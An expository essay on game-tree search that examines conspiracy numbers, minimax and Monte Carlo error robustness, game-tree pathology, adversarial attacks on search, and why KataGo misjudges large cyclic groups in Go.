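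The victory shows that a program built on conspiracy numbers could play at a high level, but not how much the conspiracy numbers contributed, because the program also had a good deal of hardware. Lorenz (2002), in *Parallel Controlled Conspiracy Number Search*, reports that 159 processors made the search about 50 times as fast. At that size, it examined between 3.5 and 5 million positions per second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Separating the two effects would require a match against an alpha-beta program with the same evaluator, opening moves and computers. Lorenz later worked on Brutus, a chess program that ran on specialized chips and also won the Lippstadt tournament, by two points, according to ChessBase's *Sensational computer victory at GM tournament*.

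### Hex and Othello

In Hex, players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. An evaluator can't compare positions by counting pieces, as it can in chess. One good way to rate the possible moves is to treat the board as an electrical circuit and measure the voltage drop across each cell. This works well for moves from the same position, but scores from different positions can't be compared reliably, and minimax depends on comparing leaves from all over the tree.

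Pawlewicz and Hayward therefore based their search on each move's score relative to the other moves from the same position. Their program, DeepHex, played on an 11-by-11 board against two Hex programs that were current or former champions. It beat Wolve, which uses alpha-beta, by a wide margin at every time limit. It was slightly ahead of MoHex, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, once each program had four minutes per move.

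This is a fairer test of the search than Lippstadt was, because the opponents were programs built for the same game and the time limits were controlled. But DeepHex differed from them in more than its use of conspiracy numbers. In a follow-up, Pawlewicz and Hayward (2015) found that the most important feature was the program's multi-step method for giving a new leaf its first values. The search also ran well on two processor threads but less efficiently on four or eight.

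Hiroyuki Iida's group in Japan has used conspiracy numbers to judge positions rather than to choose which leaf to expand. In some of this work, the group looks for critical moments at which a player should change strategy, gamble or resign. In *Single Conspiracy Number Analysis in Checkers*, Busala, Song and colleagues studied the numbers as a sign of whether a position is winning or losing.

Vu and colleagues, from the same group, used the whole set of conspiracy numbers to correct the root value. They treated a value that needs few changes as more likely than one that needs many, and averaged the values, weighting each by 1 divided by its conspiracy number. The current value gets a weight of 1. Suppose a position is worth 5, and it takes one change to bring it to 4 but two to bring it to 6. The weights of 4, 5 and 6 are then 1, 1 and ½, and the average is 4.8. The corrected value is slightly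 below 5 because it takes fewer changes to lower the position's value than to raise it.

They tested this in Othello with two simple hand-written evaluators, in matches of 40 games. With one evaluator, the corrected values made little difference, and the program that relied most on them lost to plain alpha-beta 21 to 19. With the other, the same program won 28 to 12. Two equally strong players would produce a score that lopsided only about once in 60 matches, but the paper reports six of these 40-game matches, so the chance of at least one such score is closer to one in ten.

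Other results in the paper make the gain look doubtful. When programs with the second evaluator played programs with the first, plain alpha-beta scored 59.5 points out of 120, while the two versions that used conspiracy numbers scored 50 and 48.5. All the programs searched five turns deep, regardless of how long it took. Conspiracy numbers require the full minimax tree, without pruning, so with equal time plain alpha-beta could have searched deeper. Vu and colleagues name this extra work as the method's most notable drawback.

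### Opponents who know the program

These experiments all measured success by test positions solved, games won against ordinary opponents, or time saved by adding processors. None of them let an opponent study a fixed program to find positions its evaluator misjudges. They also didn't measure how often wrong estimates come in pairs, although P.ConNerS depended on this. Its search aimed to protect the move from one wrong leaf, but two could be enough to change it.

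The nearest thing to such a test happened by accident at Lippstadt. One of the players who beat P.ConNerS in 1999 was an H. Matthias, presumably the Heiner Matthias whom ICGA lists as the author of its opening book (the stored moves it used at the start of a game). If so, he knew the program better than anyone else in the tournament except Lorenz. Four of the program's 1999 opponents played it again in 2000. Together they scored one point out of four in 1999 and two out of four in 2000, when Slobodjan, who had drawn the first time, beat it. One would expect such an improvement if people learn a program's weaknesses by playing it, but four games a year are far too few to tell, and Lorenz may have changed the program in between.

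## When does a larger count mean a safer decision?

P.ConNerS protected its move against one wrong leaf by requiring two leaf-disjoint strategies on each side of the comparison. How much safety the second strategy adds depends on why leaves are wrong. An evaluator that makes random errors will rarely misjudge both of the leaves needed to overturn the move. An attacker who can change the estimates will choose those two leaves, and an evaluator with a systematic error may misjudge both without any attacker.

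### Independent errors

Ulf Lorenz and Burkhard Monien analyzed random evaluation errors in *Error analysis in minimax trees* (2004). In their model, every leaf is really a win or a loss, and the evaluator independently misreads each one with a small probability e, taking a win for a loss or a loss for a win. Minimax then carries the readings up to the root.

Lorenz and Monien proved that searching is useful if and only if at least two leaf-disjoint strategies prove the root's true value. If there are k such strategies, the chance of getting the root's value wrong shrinks like e^k as the evaluator's error rate, e, gets smaller. Halving e therefore divides that chance by about 2 when k is 1, 4 when k is 2 and 8 when k is 3.

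The equality between strategies and conspiracies explains why. The root value is wrong only if each of the k strategies contains a wrong leaf. A strategy with s leaves contains one with probability at most s × e. The strategies share no leaves, so they fail independently, and the chance that all of them fail is at most (s × e)^k. The risk can't be of a smaller order, because some conspiracy has only k leaves, and the probability that exactly those leaves are wrong is close to e^k. With a single strategy, searching may still reduce the error slightly, but the error stays roughly proportional to e however good the evaluator becomes.

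The eight-leaf tree has leaves (5, 4) and (6, 5) under A, and (2, 1) and (1, 0) under B. A leaf is high if it is worth more than 3 and low otherwise, so all of A's leaves are high and all of B's are low. The program always plays A if it evaluates A as high and B as low. Suppose the evaluator misclassifies each leaf 5% of the time.

- A reads low if the evaluator misreads both leaves of A1 or both leaves of A2. The probability is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)², or about 0.5%.
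- B reads high if the evaluator misreads at least one leaf of B1 and at least one of B2. The probability is (2 × 0.05 − 0.05²)², or about 0.95%.

Both risks are far below 5% and of order e², as expected with two leaf-disjoint strategies on each side. A is safer because the program has four strategies for keeping A high (either leaf of A1 with either leaf of A2), although at most two are disjoint at once. The opponent has only two strategies for keeping B low.

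The chance that at least one of the two readings is wrong is about 1.4%. A quick estimate is 6 × 0.05² = 1.5%, which counts the six pairs of leaves that can reverse the order of A and B. If the evaluator's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the risk falls to about 0.06%.

The quick estimate also shows that, for a given conspiracy number, the risk grows with the number of conspiracies of that size. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies and the program has exactly two winning answers to each. The conspiracy number is 2, but 30 pairs of leaves could produce a wrong result. At an error rate of 5%, the program misreads the position 7.2% of the time, which is worse than evaluating it directly without searching. At an error rate of 1%, the search is wrong only 0.3% of the time and is well worth doing. A larger count always means a safer decision once errors are rare enough, but how rare they must be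 depends on the tree.

### When deeper search makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered a large class of games in which searching deeper with minimax leads to worse decisions, an effect that became known as game-tree pathology. It puzzled people because chess and checkers programs had reliably improved with every extra turn of search.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) traces the effect to a single type of position. Suppose the program must choose between two moves, and the evaluator gives the wrong value for each resulting leaf with probability e. Evaluating the position directly would also be wrong with probability e.

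| The two leaves are really | Chance of misreading the position | With e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wins | e² | 0.25% |
| A win and a loss | e(1 − e) | 4.75% |
| Both losses | 1 − (1 − e)² | 9.75% |

Searching one turn further hurts only in a lost position, where one false win is enough to mislead the program because it will choose that move. With 30 losing moves instead of two, the program finds at least one false win 79% of the time. Any game that both sides can win contains positions like this, so Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that every interesting game is pathological in some positions.

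Searching a second turn can undo the damage. If the opponent can choose between two such lost positions, the program goes wrong only if it mistakes both for wins, which is why B's risk fell to 0.95% in the eight-leaf tree. Whether depth helps overall therefore depends on how wins and losses are distributed among neighboring positions.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl studied a tree in which they lie entirely at random. Each leaf is a win with the same probability, whatever its neighbors are. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, set out Pearl's formulas for two moves per position. Let p be the probability that a position is a win for the player to move, α the chance of taking a loss for a win, and β the chance of taking a win for a loss. One turn further up the tree, the new values are

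p′ = 1 − p²

α′ = 1 − (1 − β)²

β′ = α × [(1 − p)α + 2p(1 − β)] / (1 + p)

The formula for p′ holds because a player loses only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If p starts at about 0.618, it stays there at every level, but with any other starting value, a deep enough tree will almost certainly have the same result at the root every time.

The table below applies these formulas with an error rate of 5% and compares the result with a tree in which every leaf is a loss for the program and the opponent moves first.

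| Turns searched | Error when neighboring leaves are unrelated | Error when every leaf is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.95% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 0.036% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 0.00005% |

The evaluator's errors are independent in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the true values. Pathology in Pearl's model requires neighboring positions to have unrelated *results*. Lorenz and Monien assume only unrelated *errors* and take the true values as given, so their theorem covers both columns. In the right-hand column, the number of leaf-disjoint strategies doubles every two turns, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. In the left-hand column, many trees have only one such strategy, and after six turns there are on average 3.6 leaves that could each change the result alone.

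Lim and Lee point out that if a tree has b moves at every position, changing one randomly chosen node affects the node two turns above it with a probability of at most 1/b. With 30 moves per position and six turns, a random leaf therefore has at most one chance in 27,000 of changing the root by itself. But the tree has 729 million leaves, so up to 27,000 of them could each change the root alone.

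Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, tested both kinds of tree with a board game invented by Pearl. The board is a grid of squares marked 1 or −1 at random. The players take turns cutting it into equal strips and keeping only one, and the last square left decides the winner. The evaluator calculates the share of favorable squares. Nau also tried a version in which the marks depend on running totals along the branches of the game tree, so neighboring squares tend to be alike.

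In games of seven turns with five choices at each, Nau measured how often the program preferred a winning move to a losing one, which a coin toss would do half the time. With random squares, the program was right 59.4% of the time when it searched one turn deep and 53.8% of the time when it searched five. With similar neighbors, it improved from 96.9% to 99.8%. Each figure comes from 3,200 simulated games. Nau explains that searching deeper doesn't make chess programs choose worse moves because one move changes a chess position only a little, so the positions a player chooses between are usually about equally strong.

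Nau also proved that when positions have many moves, searching deeper can leave a program unable to tell its moves apart. Suppose every position has 30 moves and the evaluator gives 10% of leaves its top score, more or less independently. A position one turn above the leaves gets the top score if at least one of its moves leads to a top score, and a position two turns above gets it only if all of its moves do. Two turns up, 27% of positions have the top score, and four turns up, 99.8% do. All the program's moves then look equally perfect, and it has to choose at random. With 30 moves, this happens whenever more than about 8% of leaves start with the top score.

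Pearl suggested that early endings also help ordinary games avoid pathology. In a tree with random results, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra turn to avoid it, which is hard to achieve. But many lines in chess end early, in checkmate for example, and their values are exact. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this by adding to an evaluator for Pearl's game a check for a few patterns that guarantee a win, such as a complete row of one player's squares. Pathology disappeared in every setting where plain counting had produced it. This fits the recursion for conspiracy numbers, in which a leaf whose value is certain can never be part of a conspiracy.

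It's less clear that either explanation is enough for real games. In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found that similar neighbors and plentiful chances to blunder did not fully account for minimax's success in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) proposes an explanation that doesn't need similar neighbors and instead gives positions a range of values rather than just a win or loss. In *The phenomenon of decision oscillation*, Levene and Fenner (2023) discuss chess programs that play better when they search deeper, even though they give their leaves random numbers. This is probably because a player with more moves has more random numbers to choose from, so the search favors mobility, which is useful in chess.

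Pathology occurs in real games, but mostly in only some positions. Zuckerman and colleagues report that between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames studied were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. In Kalah, an African game of moving seeds between pits, deeper search made decisions worse throughout the game when there were enough moves to choose from. To avoid pathology, Zuckerman and colleagues pass an estimated error up the tree with each value, and rely on a shallower search wherever going deeper would increase the error.

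### An attacker who rewrites leaves

Now suppose that an attacker can pick any k leaves and give them any values. The attacker can make the program prefer another move if and only if the decision conspiracy number is k or less.

This follows from the definition and needs no assumption about how often the evaluator errs, how large its errors are, or whether they occur together. In the eight-leaf tree, rewriting any single leaf leaves at least one strategy intact on each side, so the program still plays A.

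The guarantee also works in reverse, which is useful during a game because a program has only its own estimates and no way to tell which are wrong. Suppose the decision conspiracy number is 5 and at most four leaves have the wrong value. Correcting those leaves can't change the move, so the program has already found the move that the true values would give. Every estimate in hundredths of a pawn is slightly wrong, but it's enough to count the leaves that lie on the wrong side of a threshold separating the chosen move from its rivals.

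Without the assumption of independence, however, we can infer little about probabilities from the guarantee. Suppose each leaf in the eight-leaf tree still has a 5% error rate, but the errors depend on one another. If the evaluator never misreads two leaves at once, the program always reads A as high and B as low, so the risk is zero. But the errors could instead always come in pairs. The evaluator might misread both leaves of A1 in 5% of cases, both leaves of A2 in another 5%, one leaf of B1 and one of B2 in another 5%, and the other leaves of B1 and B2 in a final 5%. Each leaf is still wrong 5% of the time, but the risk is now 20%, compared with 1.4% under independence. Testing the evaluator one leaf at a time could not distinguish these cases.

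For a conspiracy number of c, the risk is at most the average number of wrong leaves divided by c. With eight leaves, an error rate of 5% and a conspiracy number of 2, this limit is 0.4 / 2, or 20%, which the paired errors reach. A larger count lowers the limit only if the average number of wrong leaves doesn't grow along with it, but the two usually grow together in a deeper search.

The number of leaves grows much faster than the count. In a search six turns deep with 30 moves at every turn, the decision conspiracy number can't exceed 900 (unless some leaves are certain). To make the chosen move look bad, an attacker needs only one line of replies for the opponent but has to spoil all of the program's answers to it. The program has two more turns after its first move, with 30 answers at each, which makes 30 × 30 leaves. The search has 729 million leaves in total, so an attacker who could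 rewrite one leaf in a thousand would have more than enough.

The guarantee assumes a finished tree and the true decision conspiracy number. When a program uses its estimates to decide which leaf to expand next, an attacker who rewrites a value can also change which leaves the tree contains, an effect the count leaves out. The recursion can also get the number wrong when there are transpositions.

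### A fault that many leaves share

Correlated errors don't need an attacker. Suppose there is some feature of the game that the evaluator doesn't understand, and that with probability q this feature is present in all the positions that follow B, so that the evaluator reads every leaf under B as high. Otherwise the errors are independent as before, with a risk of r. The chance of misreading B is then

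q + (1 − q) × r

With q = 1% and r = 0.95%, this comes to about 1.9%. If the program searches two turns deeper and finds only more losses, r falls to 0.036% and the total to 1.04%. After two more turns, the total is 1.00%. Adding more leaves can never bring the total below q, because the new leaves have the same fault as the old ones. Over these searches, the number of changes needed to raise B goes from 2 to 4 to 8. If the errors were independent, the program would now be wrong about B once in two million decisions, but it is wrong once in a hundred.

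The error rate of single leaves gives little warning of this. The shared fault raises it from 5% to just under 6%.

A fault only has to affect every leaf in one conspiracy to do this, and under B that could be one leaf of B1 and one leaf of B2. A deeper search removes some shared faults. An evaluator that counts pieces in the middle of a queen exchange will be wrong at many leaves at once, but the error disappears once the search reaches the recapture. The floor applies to faults that come from misjudging features that stay on the board longer than the program can look ahead.

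Some shared errors are harmless. If the evaluator overrates every leaf in the eight-leaf tree by 2 points, A rises from 5 to 7 and B from 1 to 3. Adding the same amount to every leaf adds that amount to every minimax value, so the program still plays A. Sadikov and colleagues observed something like this in the king and rook endgame. As Zuckerman and colleagues describe the result, deeper search could make the estimated values less accurate but the choice of move more accurate. The evaluator had a similar bias at every leaf, so the leaves stayed in the right order.

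But a program can also choose badly because an error cancels. Suppose its queen is trapped and will be lost in a dozen turns, which is further ahead than the program can search, and the evaluator's score doesn't reflect the loss. Moves A and B leave the queen trapped, while C saves it by giving up a pawn.

| Move | Program's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | −7.8 |
| B | +1.0 | −8.0 |
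| C | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The nine-point error is the same for A and B, so it cancels, and the program correctly ranks A slightly above B. But a difference of a fifth of a pawn hardly matters when both moves lose the queen. C gets no credit for saving the queen because the evaluator already counts it as safe. The program's choice depends on small differences that would be irrelevant to anyone who saw the danger, and a high decision conspiracy number would only mean that many leaf evaluations support those differences.

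The direction of a shared error matters too. Lim and Lee studied programs that save time by discarding some moves without searching them. Discarding the program's own moves can only lower the values in the tree, and discarding the opponent's replies can only raise them. They proved that errors which only lower values never make a correctly valued move fall in the ranking. If the program undervalues its best move, it can still play the second best. But errors that raise values may lift the worst move above a correctly valued best move.

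In their simulations, every position had five moves, and each tree was missing three randomly chosen moves. When the missing moves were the program's own, it almost never chose the fourth or fifth best move. When they were the opponent's, it chose those moves much more often. An evaluator that overlooks a threat makes the same kind of mistake as a program that discards the opponent's best reply, so overlooking threats is probably more dangerous than overlooking opportunities.

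### An opponent who only makes moves

In an ordinary game the opponent can't rewrite anything, because the evaluator runs on the program's own computer. The opponent can only make legal moves. The conspiracy number gives no protection against this seemingly much weaker form of attack.

The earlier calculation put q, the chance that a shared fault affects the leaves under B, at 1%. That chance depends on which positions come up. Against ordinary opponents, a position that triggers the fault may arise once in a hundred decisions or once in a million. An opponent who knows what triggers the fault can steer the game toward such a position. If the steering succeeds, q rises to nearly 100%, and the lowest possible risk rises with it.

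Random noise affects leaves regardless of where they are in the tree, and an attacker who rewrites leaves picks the most damaging ones in a given tree. An opponent who steers the game changes which tree the program searches, and leads it to a position whose leaves it evaluates incorrectly even though no one has changed them. Because no leaves were rewritten, the guarantee against k rewritten leaves still holds while the program plays a losing move.

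The count may not fall. Suppose the opponent has steered the game into the eight-leaf tree and a shared fault adds 10 points to every leaf under B.

| Move | True leaves | Leaves as the program sees them | Value the program sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4), (6, 5) | (5, 4), (6, 5) | 5 |
| B | (2, 1), (1, 0) | (12, 11), (11, 10) | 11 |

The program now plays B, which is really worth 1. At least two leaves must change for it to switch to A: both leaves of B1, both leaves of B2, or one leaf of A1 and one of A2. The decision conspiracy number is therefore 2, the same as when the program correctly chose A. If the program searched further and the fault also affected all the new leaves under B, the count would rise, and it would take more corrections to bring the program back to A.

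The program therefore can't use the count, whether it is 2 or 200, to tell a sound decision from one that the opponent has prepared. Steering works only if the evaluator has a fault that covers whole conspiracies and the opponent can reach the positions that trigger it, even though the program chooses half the moves on the way there. The number of leaves that would have to change doesn't show whether either condition holds.

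## Does the count apply to Monte Carlo tree search?

McAllester defined the conspiracy number for minimax, where one leaf can set the value of the root. The strongest Go programs average leaf values, so a single leaf usually has little influence. A similar count exists for averages, and it is easy to compute if the number of visits to each move stays fixed.

Suppose each leaf value is a chance of winning between 0 and 1, and each visit to a move adds one leaf to that move's average. If a move has n visits, changing one of its leaves by d changes its average by d/n. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose move A has 800 visits and every leaf under it has the value 0.60, while move B has 100 visits and every leaf under it has the value 0.50.

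| Change | Effect of one leaf on the gap | Leaves needed to close the gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a leaf under B from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 / 100 = 0.005 | 20 |
| Lower a leaf under A from 0.6 to 0 | 0.6 / 800 = 0.00075 | 134 |

It therefore takes 20 changed leaves to bring B level, and a 21st puts it ahead. If the leaves have different values, we can rank them by how much changing each could narrow the gap, then change them in order, largest effect first, until the gap is gone. The effects add up, so we don't need recursion. If half of B's leaves were worth 0 and the other half 1, B's average would still be 0.50, but changing 10 of the zeros would bring B level.

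Unlike the minimax count, the count for an average depends on the size of the errors. If leaf values had no upper limit, an adversary could raise the average to any level by corrupting a single leaf, and the count would always be 1.

The count also grows in proportion to the visits. With ten times as many visits and the same averages, B would need 200 changed leaves, which is still a fifth of the leaves under B. If the evaluator scores one in five lost or even positions as a certain win, searching longer doesn't help.

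### Averaging and independent errors

Averaging works very well against independent errors. If each leaf value is off by a random amount, typically about 0.2, the average of B's 100 leaves is typically off by only 0.02, and A's by less than 0.01, so a gap of 0.10 will almost never reverse.

*Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026), a paper on analog chips, tested this with an evaluator for Go on a 9-by-9 board. It added fresh random noise to the network at every evaluation. At the highest noise level, the network's preferred move without search matched its noise-free choice in only 57% of positions. With 200 simulations per move, the program still won 93% of its games against a search that used random playouts. There were only 30 games at each noise level and the opponent was weak, so the test could have missed a moderate loss of strength. *Demystifying MuZero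 Planning* (2024) found a similar benefit in a DeepMind program that learns its own model of the game. In Go, values averaged over many positions were much more accurate than individual values.

Doerr and Lorenz extended their analysis of leaf errors to games with dice, where the value before a roll is the average over its outcomes. They found that leaf-disjoint strategies still ensure robustness, but that a position can also be robust without them. For example, suppose a roll has ten equally likely outcomes, each leading to a leaf worth 1, and the program needs an average of at least 0.5. A strategy has to cover every outcome, so it contains all ten leaves, and the count of leaf-disjoint strategies is only 1. But it takes six errors, each changing a leaf from 1 to 0, to bring the average below 0.5.

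When the visit counts are fixed, a Monte Carlo average resembles a dice roll in which each move's probability is its share of the visits, so the same extra robustness applies. Althöfer (1988) outlined a proof that the alternatives to minimax known at the time were no better at correcting errors. But that proof predates Monte Carlo tree search, and Doerr and Lorenz average only over dice, not over the players' choices.

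### When leaf values decide the visits

The problem with the fixed-visit count is that these programs usually play the move with the most visits, and changing leaves can't alter which move that is if the visits are fixed. The 20 changed leaves bring B's average level with A's, but A still has 800 visits, so the program still plays it.

In a real search, the values found so far determine where the next visits go. KataGo's selection formula would produce roughly the 800 and 100 visits above if the policy output gave A a probability of 0.62 and B 0.38. If the evaluator then scores the first 20 leaves under B as 1, B looks excellent, so the search visits it more often and finds more leaves with the correct value of 0.5, which bring B's average back down. After 900 simulations, B has about 175 visits and an average of 0.56, and the program plays A.

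Underrating the right move has the opposite effect, because the search then makes fewer of the visits that would correct the error. If the evaluator scores the first 30 leaves under A as 0, the search doesn't return to A until about 550 simulations have passed. A can then get fewer than 400 visits in total, and the program plays B. With fixed visits, it took 134 errors to lower A's average to B's.

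Far fewer are enough if the policy output also undervalues the right move. Give A a policy probability of 0.1 and B 0.9, and leave the leaf values as they were. Without errors, A gets about 620 of the 900 visits and B 280, and the fixed-visit count is about 56. But suppose the first four leaves under A come out as 0. A's average is then 0, and its selection score is

0 + 1.1 × 0.1 × √N / (1 + 4) = 0.022 × √N

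B's score is about 0.54, so the search returns to A only when N reaches about 600. Every remaining simulation then goes to A, and its average recovers to 0.59, well above B's. But A finishes with about 300 visits to B's 600, so the program plays B because of four wrong leaves. With six wrong leaves, the search would never have returned to A.

A bad move B can also keep looking good if the evaluator misjudges the first few leaves after the one reply that refutes it. The search then rarely visits that reply, so B's average stays too high.

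Selection formulas of this kind come from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who alters the payouts reported to the gambler's algorithm. In one experiment, a standard algorithm had ten million pulls across two machines. It normally pulled the worse machine 156 times, but under attack it pulled the better machine only twice. Most of the attack came near the start, after which the algorithm was unlikely to return to the better machine. The total alteration needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls, and *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced it to the square root of the logarithm. But Jun and colleagues let the attacker change a payout by any amount. An evaluator's values lie between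 fixed limits, so depriving a move of visits takes several bad leaves rather than one.

The search can neglect the right move even if every value is correct. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) points out that the statistics behind an early and widely used selection formula assume independent results from a fixed distribution. In a tree, the results depend on which leaves the search has visited. In the paper's example, a single player moves along a chain and can stop or continue at each step. With 20 steps, stopping gives a reward of 0.95 at the first, 0.90 at the second and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives 1.

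*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) applies AlphaZero's selection formula to this chain, with equal policy probabilities for stopping and continuing. By its bound, the search needs at least 2^256 (about 10^77) simulations to reach the best ending. (The paper prints 2^2048, apparently because the calculation used natural logarithms where the formula uses base 2.) Trying every line in a binary tree of that depth would take about a million simulations. The chain is built to mislead the search, and a policy output that favored continuing would help a great deal.

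### Traps

Misleading positions occur naturally in chess. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) examines moves that let the opponent force a quick win. Such a move is called a level-5 trap if the win takes at most five turns, where each player's move counts as one turn. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of the positions 47 turns into the game contained a shallow trap.

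They then tested UCT, the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search, which has no policy output and starts by treating all moves alike. UCT examined as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. Values run from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a trap should score −1.

| Trap in the position | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
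| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

For traps at levels 5 and 7, UCT gave the losing move almost the same value as the move it ranked highest. The researchers also started the search from the position after the trap move, so that every simulation passed through it. UCT's value for that position soon fell to −1 for the level-3 trap. For the deeper traps, it generally stayed above −0.15, even when UCT searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed. With the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95% of its effort on positions deeper than the forced win.

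Ramanujan and colleagues measured such traps only in chess, but they think traps are very unlikely in Go, because the winner is the player with more territory, not the first to capture a particular piece. This would help explain why Monte Carlo tree search succeeded in Go long before it did in chess.

### When longer searches choose worse moves

Game-tree pathology, in which deeper minimax searches lead to worse decisions, has a counterpart in Monte Carlo tree search. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for it in artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move loses it with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 1, exactly one move keeps the win.

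With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the program's winning move and its losing move lead to these shares of won positions:

| Further turns searched | Won positions after the right move | Won positions after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| 5 | 22 of 32 | 21 of 32 |

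The right move is always ahead by one leaf, which after ten turns is one leaf in 1,024. A search that spread its visits evenly could hardly distinguish the moves, and one wrong evaluation would make them equal. Minimax would still choose correctly if every leaf value were correct.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT becomes pathological in these games, even with perfect leaf values, if its formula gives enough weight to neglected moves. The proof requires a weight over 200,000 for a search of 10,000 positions, but the effect appeared at much lower weights in their experiments. They generated 500 games for each setting, took the evaluator's errors from Stockfish evaluations, and compared searches of between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches chose worse moves in every setting. At 0.9 this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search explored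 widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

Between 40% and 50% of the sampled chess positions had critical rates above 0.9, but the rate varies during a real game and stays fixed in the artificial games. Minimax was also pathological in many of the artificial games, so the experiments don't show that averaging is the worse method. They also didn't test UCT for pathology in any real game or include a policy output, which would normally concentrate the visits on fewer moves.

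### Published counts

Nobody appears to have published a conspiracy count for a search with a learned evaluator. The bibliography in the Chessprogramming wiki's conspiracy numbers article runs to 2018, and none of its titles mentions a learned evaluator or Monte Carlo tree search.

The closest work is *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Kowalski, Soemers and colleagues, 2025), which uses proof numbers to add a bonus to the selection score of moves from which a forced win looks easy to prove. The bonus is meant for tactical games, where the winning line is narrow and the averages converge too slowly. In tests on 11 board games, it brought the win rate to around 80% in eight and above 60% in the other three. But proof numbers don't measure how many evaluations would have to be wrong to change the chosen move.

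To measure this count for a program like KataGo, a researcher would have to alter some leaf values and rerun the search, because the alterations change which leaves the search visits. Finding the smallest set of alterations that changes the move could take a very large number of reruns. Finding any set that changes the move is easier, and its size would give an upper limit on the count.

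## Why does one network misjudge many leaves at once?

The best-studied error that many leaves share occurs in Go, where KataGo and several other strong programs tend to misjudge cyclic groups (rings of connected stones).

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed. Under most rules, a player can't make a move that leaves the new stone without a liberty unless it captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is therefore alive, because the opponent can't fill either eye while the other is open. Groups without two eyes often have to race to capture each other, and a single liberty can decide the race.

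A cyclic group surrounds some enemy stones and connects back to itself. If other enemy stones surround the group from outside, it needs two eyes or enough liberties to survive. If a ring of 50 stones dies, its owner loses 50 points and the opponent gains 50, which is enough to decide most games.

### How a network might miscount a ring

For years, KataGo used a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines the numbers at each point on the board with those at the points around it, so information about a distant stone has to travel from neighbor to neighbor through many layers.

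KataGo's developer, Wu, suggests that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. A stone that receives a total of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own passes 4 to the west. A second total runs from west to east. Adding the totals that arrive from each side to a stone's own liberties gives the count for the whole group.

Suppose an open chain of 20 stones has 5 liberties, each beside a single stone, and the totals move one stone per layer. After 19 layers, the totals from both ends have reached every stone, and the count stays at 5. If the same chain closes into a ring, the totals never reach an end. After 20 layers they have gone all the way around both ways, and the count at a stone with no liberties of its own is 10. After 40 layers it is 20. A group close to capture would then look safe. A real network learns a separate rule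 for each layer, so its miscount won't necessarily grow this regularly.

The network may count eyes in the same way. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, describes a rule that walks along the group in every direction and adds up eyes or liberties until the group ends. Two eyes are enough to make a group alive, so if the rule counted one eye twice on a ring, the network could wrongly judge the group alive.

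To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already included. This takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a graph search and forget to mark visited nodes. The recursion for conspiracy numbers has a similar weakness when there are transpositions.

Self-play rarely produces positions that would teach the network the better rule. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years. When a large ring appears, it is often alive anyway, so the wrong count still leads to the right judgment. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers are enough to recognize them.

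### Breaking the ring

The counting rule is a hypothesis, but Wu tested whether the ring itself causes the error. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so the surrounding stones no longer connected in a full loop, while the enemy group inside remained surrounded. The error consistently disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or between the ring and the stones inside it.

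Wu described these edits in reply to a skeptic, who had pointed out that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu answered that this supports his explanation, because if the network handles interior liberties well in other groups but fails when there is a large ring, the ring is the likely cause.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports similar comparisons with even smaller edits. In a hand-built position, swapping the colors of two adjacent stones broke the ring. The swap didn't change the score, the best next moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In a position from a real game, changing the color of one stone had the same effect, although it changed the true score by at most one point.

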